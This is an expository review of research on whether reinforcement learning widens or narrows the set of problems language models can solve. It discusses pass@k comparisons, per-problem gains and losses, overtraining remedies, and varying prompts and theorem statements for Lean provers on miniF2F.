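*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which fine-tuning narrowed a model and reinforcement learning did not. The agent answers questions by searching a small set of paragraphs, and some questions need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is.

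The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions. They trained one to imitate expert search records and the other with GRPO, using the correctness of its final answers as the reward. They then drew 64 attempts from each model on 100 new two-step questions, allowing up to five rounds of search per attempt.

| Model | Distinct search sequences per question | Questions solved at least once |
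|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 | 77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.7 | 73 |
| GRPO | 45.5 | 81 |

Both copies saw the same questions, so the difference must come from the training signal or the expert records. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. Chance would produce such a split only about 2% of the time. The GRPO model also solved five questions that the original model missed, and missed one that the original solved, but chance could easily explain that difference.

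This is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves strategies. The GRPO model's pass@1 on these questions was 33.5%, slightly below the original model's 36.3%, so training had not raised first-attempt accuracy, which usually rises when strategies narrow. Zhai and colleagues also count any difference in the search terms as a new sequence, even if the plan is the same. The large drop from 40.1 to 14.7 suggests that imitation made the agent's searches much more uniform, though not necessarily its plans.

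### A small share of tokens redirects the answer

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour substantially while leaving most of its token choices alone. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy trained by GRPO. At each step of an answer, they checked whether the two models had the same most likely token. If not, they inserted the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model.

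The base and trained models preferred different tokens at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, pass@1 was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the combination. Substituting those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain (confidence interval 77% to 109%). Answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% still means about 250 substitutions per answer.

The first substitution was always "Alright", the word with which the trained model begins its answers. Forcing the base model to start with this word, with no other change, raised pass@1 to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. The later substitutions added another 5.2 percentage points. Most of the classified substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and only a few were signs of checking such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 to 4.5%, so the timing of such words matters.

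A single early token can have a large effect because the model continues from it. With the substitutions, answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, even though the base model still wrote 96% of the tokens. Training could remove a strategy in the same way. If the first step of a solution determines whether the model uses algebra or geometry, making "geometry" unlikely at that step removes nearly every geometric solution, even if the model could still complete one. However, Zhang and colleagues did not count strategies, and "Alright" does not commit a model to any method. Their results make it plausible, but do not directly show, that small early choices determine a whole strategy.

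The combination also avoided much of the trained model's narrowing. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model had 15.6 distinct openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the lead over the base model is not. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions that matched the combination's pass@1, solved 61.5%. The combination shows that most of the accuracy gained in training can coexist with much of the base model's variety, but it has to run both models at every token, so it is more useful as a diagnostic than as a way to generate answers.

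## What repeated sampling can still find after training

Using fewer strategies harms repeated sampling only if the trained model solves fewer problems within the available attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025, and their results started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already find.

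### Where the pass@k curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem on six test sets, from GSM8K to AIME24. They also included two trained models with strong AIME24 scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, and ran similar comparisons for coding and mathematics with images.

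The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

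Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
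| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. After 150 steps, the model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Models trained with five other algorithms also finished slightly ahead of the base model on that measure. Whether the base model overtakes the trained model by 256 attempts therefore depends on the test problems and on how long training lasts.

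Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The Lean prover of Kruszewski and colleagues kept its coverage with a β a hundred times as large.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues argued from the crossings that the trained models' solutions were already present in the base models. As further evidence, they measured *perplexity*, which shows how predictable a text is to a model. For an answer of L tokens, it is

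exp( −(1/L) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ).

In one study, researchers drew 16 answers to each of two AIME24 problems from a 7-billion-parameter base model and from its trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was mostly in the lower part of the range for its own answers. They concluded that the base model was likely to produce such answers itself, and that its abilities limited those of the trained model.

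A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity is an average that can hide a rare but decisive choice. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and opens with a step that the base model takes once in 10,000 attempts. That step adds about 0.009 to the average negative log-probability, which raises perplexity from 1.20 to 1.21. The answer's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never give that answer.

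Calling a solution "present" in a base model also requires a limit on the number of attempts, because the model may be capable of every step and still complete the task too rarely for the full solution to be present in practice. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes the task about once in 10,000 attempts, so the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is less than 3%. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the whole task 35% of the time.

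### Problems gained and lost

A small change in coverage can hide larger gains and losses that cancel out. *The Invisible Leash* therefore compares models question by question. A question counts as gained if only the trained model ever solves it and as lost if only the starting model does. The researchers drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions. For OLMo-2-1B, they used only mathematics questions and drew 256 answers to each.

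| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but the trained models kept most of what their starting models could solve. Some of the changes are sampling noise, but noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance could therefore explain the small differences for Phi-4 and OLMo-2, but not the 48 gains and 175 losses for ProRL.

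The ProRL losses also show up in the model's perplexity on other models' solutions. On AIME24 questions it had lost, its perplexity on Claude Sonnet 4's solutions was 2.12, compared with 1.70 for its starting model. On OlympiadBench questions it had gained, its perplexity on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was 1.28, compared with 1.41 for the starting model.

### What a crossing does and does not show

Some crossings come partly from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Models do not guess uniformly, but a base model's final answers are more varied than a trained model's, which gives it more chances to be right by accident.

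In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure than pass@k, called *CoT-pass@k*. It uses the same estimator but counts an answer as correct only if the chain of thought (CoT) is also sound. They judged the reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. To allow for its errors, they ran it several times on each answer and reported results for three rules, which accepted the reasoning if at least one verdict, a majority, or all were favourable.

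They applied the measure to DAPO-32B and its base model, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

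The difference was less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch with the training data, since Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers.

Training favours sound reasoning even though the checker evaluates only the final answer, because sound reasoning is more likely to produce a correct one. Suppose 20% of a model's answers use sound reasoning and are correct 90% of the time, while the rest are correct 10% of the time. In a large GRPO group, answers with sound reasoning have an average advantage of +1.46 and the others −0.36. This difference explains why sound reasoning becomes more common on the training problems, but not how training divides its share among strategies.

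Lucky guesses cannot explain every crossing. In the hand checks described earlier, Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning for most of the hardest problems that the base model solved. They also found crossings in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Coverage also fell in the Lean experiments, where the checker accepts only valid proofs.

A trained model can also be better at a strategy than the untrained model but have a lower pass@k at large k because it rarely tries that strategy. In the earlier example, only strategy C could solve problem 2, and the untrained model had a pass@64 of 0.73. If training raises the success rate of C from 20% to 60% but lowers the chance of choosing it from 10% to 0.1%, pass@64 falls to 0.04. The trained model would still succeed three times as often per attempt as the untrained one if both were made to start with C.

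Pass@k on a problem depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. A crossing therefore means that correct answers have become less likely on some problems and more likely on others, as in that example. Matsutani and colleagues explain the crossings by the fall in the number of distinct correct solutions, but that fall alone would leave pass@k unchanged.

The sampling settings may exaggerate the effect. Yue and colleagues drew answers at a temperature of 0.6 with a *top-p* of 0.95, and *The Invisible Leash* used the same settings. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability, usually after the temperature has been applied. If a model chooses between two strategies at a single token, these settings remove the less likely one when its original probability is below about 15%, and no number of draws can then produce it. The base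 model loses rare options too, but training pushes more options below the cut-off. It is unclear how much this explains the published crossings.

### Training past the point of benefit

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, from June 2026, explains the loss of coverage by how training divides its effort among problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

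k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

A reward based on pass@k itself would weight problems by the same factor. For k = 256, the factor is 256 at p = 0 and almost zero at p = 1/8. A problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, which is about one part in 700 trillion below 1. Further updates on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but they still concentrate the policy on the answers it already produces most often. The paper calls such updates *overtraining*.

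However, one success in eight is a noisy estimate. A problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts has a pass@256 of only 40%, which leaves much room for improvement. The chance of at least one success on this problem is 1.6% in any one group of eight, and 27% across 20 groups if the success rate stays the same. A group can also make a problem look harder than it is. If the success rate is 5%, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no success, although the model is almost certain to solve the problem in 256 attempts.

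Narrowing the range of correct answers a model gives to a problem it already solves does not lower pass@256 on that problem. For the argument to hold, the harm must also come from the interference between problems described earlier.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems with at least seven successful rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. After epoch 5, the success rate on training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at around 72%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

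*The Invisible Leash* reports a similar trend for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 questions on OlympiadBench and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

To find out which updates cause the loss, researchers in the overtraining study trained separate models on problems with 0, 1, 4 or 8 successes among the eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the decline generally grew with the number of successes.

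Every rollout in these updates was wrong, so the gain did not come from rewarding newly found solutions. Plain GRPO would have skipped groups with no correct answer, but this experiment gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. Making common wrong answers less likely raises the probability of rare correct ones, so the model may have spread its attempts more widely without learning any new method.

The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 held-out problems and solved 711 others at least once. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, the model solved 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711. Many of these changes are weak evidence that the success rate on a problem changed. If the rate stayed the same and the two models' batches of attempts contain one success in total, that success falls in the trained model's batch half the time. With five successes, all of them fall in that batch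 only 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 newly solved problems had at least five correct answers, and chance could plausibly explain so few. By contrast, the base model had found at least five correct answers for 32 of the 152 lost problems.

The proposed remedy, *Bayesian Boundary Gating* (BBG), gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. It starts by treating every value of p, the model's probability of solving a problem, as equally likely. Updating on m successes in n rollouts gives a Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1) distribution. A problem's weight is the average of k(1 − p)^(k − 1) over that distribution, so it allows for uncertainty about p. The researchers set k to 16. Problems with zero, one, two and three successes out of eight have relative weights of 67%, 23%, 7% and 2%, and training ignores those with four or more.

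They combined BBG with W-RF, a method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@256, in per cent.

| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
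| W-RF with BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 without lowering pass@256. But stopping training early also recovered much of the lost coverage, and it needs no new method. The one large increase over the base model, on AIME 2025, is three problems out of 30, and each row comes from a single training run. The evidence that BBG preserves coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it extends it.

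### Training that adds solvable problems

ProRL is the best-known attempt to extend coverage by reinforcement learning alone. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, with a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model, and argued in 2025 that this expanded what the model could solve. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, whose results support that claim only for some tasks.

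Of the 48 questions that the second version of ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, the first version still led its starting model at the largest number of attempts. One of these tasks was colouring graphs with 20 vertices. On a harder graph-colouring task, the first version solved 96% of puzzles with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

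Some of ProRL's apparent gains on the puzzles could come from formatting. ProRL had learned the expected answer format by training on Reasoning Gym data, while the starting model often gave answers that the checker could not read. The researchers clarified the prompts and made the checker accept more formats before counting gains. The remaining gains suggest that ProRL learned to solve some new puzzles, perhaps by combining steps that the starting model performed unreliably.

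*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) adds help from a stronger teacher model, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every rollout fails. The researchers sample up to 256 answers per training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They pick ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve within 256. The teacher writes structured solutions to these 20 problems, and the model trains on them before GRPO begins on a wider set. The researchers repeat the cycle three times.

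In tests of five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely between models. It raised pass@256 on all three test sets for Qwen3-8B and lowered it on all three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, and 226 of these became solvable after the curriculum. These counts do not fully match the reported scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86.

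Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt per problem and 16.7% with 256. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem may have lowered its scores. If so, part of the gain from training could come from learning to finish answers in the required form.

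Each cycle starts with the teacher's solutions, so Cai and colleagues do not show that reinforcement learning alone extends coverage. A comparison in *The Invisible Leash* suggests that the supervised part matters. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model and the same dataset for both methods, supervised fine-tuning maintained or raised coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO led 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but fine-tuning led 66.9% to 55.2% with 256 attempts.

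### What a higher temperature can recover

Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely, so it can bring back strategies that training has made rare. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising a trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage.

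The rest may still come from lost variety in strategies, since token entropy mostly reflects wording.

Raising the temperature also affects every token, not just the ones where the model chooses a strategy. Suppose a trained model picks strategies A, B and C at a single token with probabilities 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001. A temperature of 1.5 raises the probability of C to about 0.01, nearly ten times as high. But if carrying out C takes another 500 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the attempt, the same temperature raises that chance to about 1% per token. The share of attempts at C without such an error then falls from 61% to 0.7%, so the model tries C more often but completes it far less often overall.

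Yue and colleagues found that a trained model's results stayed fairly stable across the sampling temperatures they tried, whereas the base model's got worse above 1.0 as its text became less coherent. A moderate increase in temperature therefore carries little risk for a trained model, but it recovers little of the lost variety. Raising the temperature only where the model chooses its strategy would avoid most of the errors that the extra randomness adds.

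## Changing the prompt of a theorem prover that repeats its opening move

Instead of retraining a model for coverage, a user can change the prompt between attempts so that the model starts each one differently, a method called *prompt perturbation*. Because the weights stay the same, the method can test what the model is already able to do as well as improve its results. If the model proves more theorems when the prompt makes it begin differently, it could already prove them, but repeated sampling from one prompt was not finding the proofs. Formal theorem proving suits this kind of test because a program can identify how each proof begins and check whether the proof is valid.

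### Lean and its tactics

Lean turns a theorem into a *proof state*, which lists the assumptions and the goals still to prove. A *tactic* is a command that changes this state. For example, `constructor` splits a goal of the form "P and Q" into two goals, `rw` rewrites an expression using a known equation or equivalence, and `have` states an intermediate claim. Other tactics are small automatic procedures: `simp` simplifies, `norm_num` evaluates numerical expressions, and `linarith` searches for a proof of a linear inequality. A proof is complete when no goals remain. Most of the provers discussed here write a whole proof without seeing the intermediate states.

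The usual test is miniF2F, whose test half has 244 theorems from school exercises and competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, print two proofs of one of them, which says that for 0 < x < π,

(9x² sin² x + 4) / (x sin x) ≥ 12.

Since x sin x is positive, multiplying by it and moving everything to one side gives (3x sin x − 2)² ≥ 0, which is always true.

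| Step | Proof opening with `rw` | Proof opening with `have` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear the denominator, showing on the same line that x sin x is positive | State and prove that x sin x is positive |
| 2 | Finish with `nlinarith`, using the square | Clear the denominator with `rw` |
| 3 | | Finish with `nlinarith`, using the square |

A count of opening tactics can overstate how varied a model's strategies are, because proofs with different openings can follow the same strategy. The count can also understate that variety, because two proofs that both open with `have` may introduce unrelated claims.

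### A fixed schedule of openings

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. The baseline used the same prompt for every attempt, while the alternative cycled through 15 *skeletons*, short pieces of proof that the model had to continue. One skeleton was empty, so the model chose the first tactic itself. The other 14 began with tactics such as `simp`, `intro`, `constructor`, `norm_num` or `linarith`. A comment before the theorem, which suggested a tactic in words, changed after each full cycle. It had eight versions, one of them blank, giving 120 different prompts.

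| Theorems proved, out of 244 | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Schedule | 55 | 58 | 60 |

Sixteen attempts with the schedule did better than 64 without it. When both conditions had 16 attempts, the model proved 20 theorems with the schedule that it failed to prove without it, and 3 theorems without the schedule that it failed to prove with it. If the schedule made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 comparisons.

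Burton repeated the 16-attempt comparison with two more random seeds. Across the three seeds, the number of theorems proved rose from 38 to 55, 35 to 44 and 37 to 48, an average gain of 12.3 with a standard deviation of 4.2. The study's headline improvement of 45% comes from the first seed, and the average over all three is 34%.

The schedule is crude, and some attempts fail on the first line because Lean rejects `constructor` when the goal has no parts to split and `linarith` when it cannot finish the goal. Using a slightly different matching of runs, Burton examined 24 theorems that the model proved only with the schedule. The model wrote a substantial continuation in 21 of them and added almost nothing to the skeleton in the other three.

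### Which changes to the prompt help

Varying the prompt might help whatever the variation contains. To check this, Burton ran three other sets of 16 prompts.

| Change between attempts | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant comments, such as "approach alpha" | 25 |
| None | 38 |
| Paraphrased instructions, such as "Complete this Lean 4 proof" | 38 |
| Tactic hints in words | 48 |
| Full schedule | 55 |

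Rewording the instruction didn't change the total, but naming a tactic helped. This fits the earlier distinction between wording and strategy, because a paraphrase doesn't suggest another way to prove the theorem.

It is less clear that forcing a tactic works better than suggesting one. The full schedule proved only 44 and 48 theorems with the other two seeds, no more than the hints proved in their single run. Only one of the schedule's first 16 attempts combined a written hint with an empty skeleton, and Burton credits that attempt with 8 of the 20 newly proved theorems.

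The model found a third fewer proofs when meaningless comments were added to its prompt, even though Lean ignores comments. A model this sensitive to superficial changes to its prompt may also do badly on a baseline prompt that differs from those it saw in training.

### How often the model opens the same way

Burton also recorded the first tactic in each of the baseline's 64 samples per theorem. The model used only one opening tactic on 120 theorems (49%), two on 69, three on 34 and between four and seven on the remaining 21. The median was two. Three tactics, `have`, `rw` and `norm_num`, accounted for 65% of all openings. Only `norm_num` is in the schedule, so the schedule mostly forces openings the model rarely uses.

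The sampling settings probably account for part of this. Burton used the same temperature (0.6) and top-p (0.95) as Yue and colleagues. If a theorem has two possible openings, these settings exclude the less likely one when its probability before they are applied is below about 15%. At a temperature of 1, the cutoff would be 5%. Some of the 120 theorems with a single opening may therefore have had a second one that the settings excluded.

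The counts of opening moves cover only this prover. They show that its openings are narrow under these settings, but not that reinforcement learning narrowed them.

### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

The pretrained model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, proved no theorems with or without the schedule. It nearly always repeated the theorem or wrote `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. From this, Burton concludes that reinforcement learning created the ability to prove theorems and then concentrated it.

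This comparison skips a stage. DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on proofs before applying reinforcement learning, and it released all three checkpoints. Xin and colleagues give their pass rates on the same 244 theorems:

| Checkpoint | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 3,200 attempts | 102,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with three example proofs in the prompt | not reported | 29.7% | 39.2% | not reported |
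| After supervised fine-tuning | 48.2% | 50.4% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.9% | 60.2% |

The pretrained model can prove theorems if the prompt shows it what a proof looks like. Most of the remaining ability came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added one to three percentage points. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate at every sampling budget, so it did not reduce coverage on this test. It could still have reduced the variety of opening moves, since a model can prove more theorems while using fewer kinds of proof.

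However, reinforcement learning from the same fine-tuned checkpoint can reduce coverage. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained the checkpoint with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others from the same collection. The trained model did much better than the original checkpoint with up to 16 attempts, but worse at the largest numbers of attempts, which went up to 512. Both teams used the same KL coefficient and group size, but DeepSeek trained on about 4,500 theorems that the fine-tuned model could prove some of the time, and used a higher learning rate. The test theorems also differed, so it is hard to say which change mattered.

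A direct test would be to run the schedule on the fine-tuned checkpoint and count its opening tactics. If that model opened its proofs in more ways and gained less from the schedule, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause of the repetition.

Burton instead compared two other provers of the same size. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is a later model trained by reinforcement learning, while Goedel-Prover-SFT had only supervised fine-tuning.

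| Prover, 16 attempts | Same prompt | Schedule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, mean of three seeds | 36.7 | 49.0 | +12.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, mean of three seeds | 97.7 | 87.7 | −10.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, one seed | 126 | 127 | +1 |

The supervised model proved fewer theorems under the schedule with every seed. Burton suggests that it already produced a broad range of openings, so the schedule only interfered. But Goedel-Prover also levelled off under repeated sampling, proving 90 theorems with 16 attempts and 90 with 32, so this does not happen only in models trained by reinforcement learning.

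That training also influenced Goedel-Prover. Lin, Tang and colleagues (*Goedel-Prover*, 2025) built it in eight rounds, each time fine-tuning DeepSeek's pretrained model on proofs that Lean had accepted. The first round used proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. Later rounds used proofs from the previous version of Goedel-Prover, so the model learned from its own successes, as it would in reinforcement learning.

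Burton accepts that the models' room for improvement could explain the pattern, and this fits the large gain for the weakest baseline. It fits the other two models less well, since Goedel-Prover had more room to improve than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 but lost ten theorems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reasoned at length before giving its final proof, so it may have dropped openings that did not suit the theorem.

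### A baseline far below the published results

The larger problem is that Burton's baseline scores are low. Burton reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 42 theorems in 32 attempts, while its developers reported about 122. The other two provers also scored much lower in Burton's tests than in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, May 2026).

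| Prover and number of attempts | Burton | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, 32 | 17.2% | 50.0% (Xin and colleagues) |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, 32 | 36.9% | 57.6% (Lin and colleagues), 56.5% (Olejniczak and colleagues) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with reasoning, 16 | 51.6% | 73.2% (Olejniczak and colleagues) |

For the first model, DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1, allowed 2,048 tokens per proof and gave Lean 300 seconds to check it, whereas Burton used a temperature of 0.6, 1,024 tokens and 120 seconds. The token limit probably doesn't explain the gap, because He and colleagues found that 512 tokens were enough for over 99.5% of samples from the fine-tuned checkpoint. Temperature cannot explain much of the gap for Goedel-Prover either, since Olejniczak and colleagues used 0.7. Checking a proof took Olejniczak and colleagues about a second, far below either time limit.

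The prompt format is a more plausible cause. Olejniczak and colleagues used the prompts that each prover's developers supply. DeepSeek put a guiding instruction before each theorem, whereas Burton ran the first two provers in plain completion mode. A fault in extracting or checking the proofs could also lower all three scores.

Even with 64 scheduled attempts, the model proved 60 theorems, about half as many as DeepSeek obtained with 32 ordinary attempts. The gain from the schedule may therefore have come partly from hints and skeletons making up for an unsuitable prompt, rather than from freeing the model from a narrow range of strategies. The loss from irrelevant comments supports this explanation, since it shows how much the model depends on the prompt's form.

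The theorems that the schedule added were mostly easy. Burton graded each theorem's difficulty by how many of the other provers' baselines solved it, and 15 of the net gain of 17 fell in the two easiest groups. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved three theorems with the schedule that no baseline in the study had proved. But Xin and colleagues had already published the older model's proofs of two of these, possibly found after many more attempts. One of these theorems is that x⁵ never equals y² + 4 for integers x and y. The proof uses remainders after division by 11. Fifth powers leave 0, 1 or 10, while y² + 4 leaves 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9.

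The plateau between 32 and 64 attempts is also weak evidence. It comes from a single seed, and in DeepSeek's results the same doubling adds only 0.7 percentage points, or fewer than two theorems, so a run that adds none is unsurprising. DeepSeek eventually proves about 25 more theorems, but only with 3,200 times as many attempts. Independent sampling from this model therefore gives steeply diminishing returns, but it does not stop at 42 theorems.

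Xin and colleagues also varied the prompt with their stronger baseline, alternating between an instruction to reason in comments and one to write only code. The instructions had complementary strengths, but splitting 102,400 attempts between them raised the pass rate only from 60.2% to 60.7%, about one theorem. This experiment did not test forced openings, whose value under DeepSeek's settings is still unknown.

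### Rewriting the theorem instead of the instruction

Rewording an instruction leaves the theorem unchanged, so Lean starts from the same proof state and exactly the same proofs are valid. Olejniczak and colleagues instead replace the theorem statement with an equivalent one. For example, one miniF2F problem asks how many positive integers satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20, and a rewritten version uses (x + 2)² < 20. The equivalence is obvious to a person, but the prover receives different text and starts from a different proof state.

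A proof of the rewritten theorem may not be valid for the original. Lean does not automatically treat n + 1 and 1 + n as the same expression, and a short proof that works for one can fail for the other. Each rewriting therefore needs a *certificate*, a Lean proof that the rewritten theorem implies the original.

The researchers used a language model to write 5 to 15 rewritings of each miniF2F problem, certified them in both directions, and removed by hand those that made a problem much harder or easier. They also built a method that creates rewritings during use by applying reversible lemmas from Lean's library. It keeps the original and the seven statements most predictable to the prover. A proof of the original then consists of the rewriting steps followed by the model's proof. Like Burton's skeletons, this method fixes how the proof begins, but Lean has already confirmed that the first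 steps work, and the model is given the statement they lead to.

As with different approaches, spreading attempts over several rewritings helps when the success rate varies between them. If N attempts are split evenly over K rewritings with success rates s₁ to s_K, the chance of at least one proof is

1 − E[ (1 − s₁)^(N/K) × … × (1 − s_K)^(N/K) ],

where E averages over the choice of rewritings. Take a theorem for which half of the rewritings have a success rate of 10% and the rest are hopeless. Spending 64 attempts on one randomly chosen rewriting succeeds 50% of the time, while eight attempts on each of eight rewritings succeed 93% of the time. Olejniczak and colleagues proved that using more rewritings never lowers the expected result, provided that the success rates are independent draws from one distribution.

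That condition leaves out an advantage of the original wording. The table gives pass rates on the miniF2F test theorems with 64 attempts. All provers write proofs directly, without extended reasoning.

| Prover | Original only | One random rewriting | Eight certified rewritings | Original and seven generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.8% | 55.2% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 57.1% |
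| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.8% | 67.6% |

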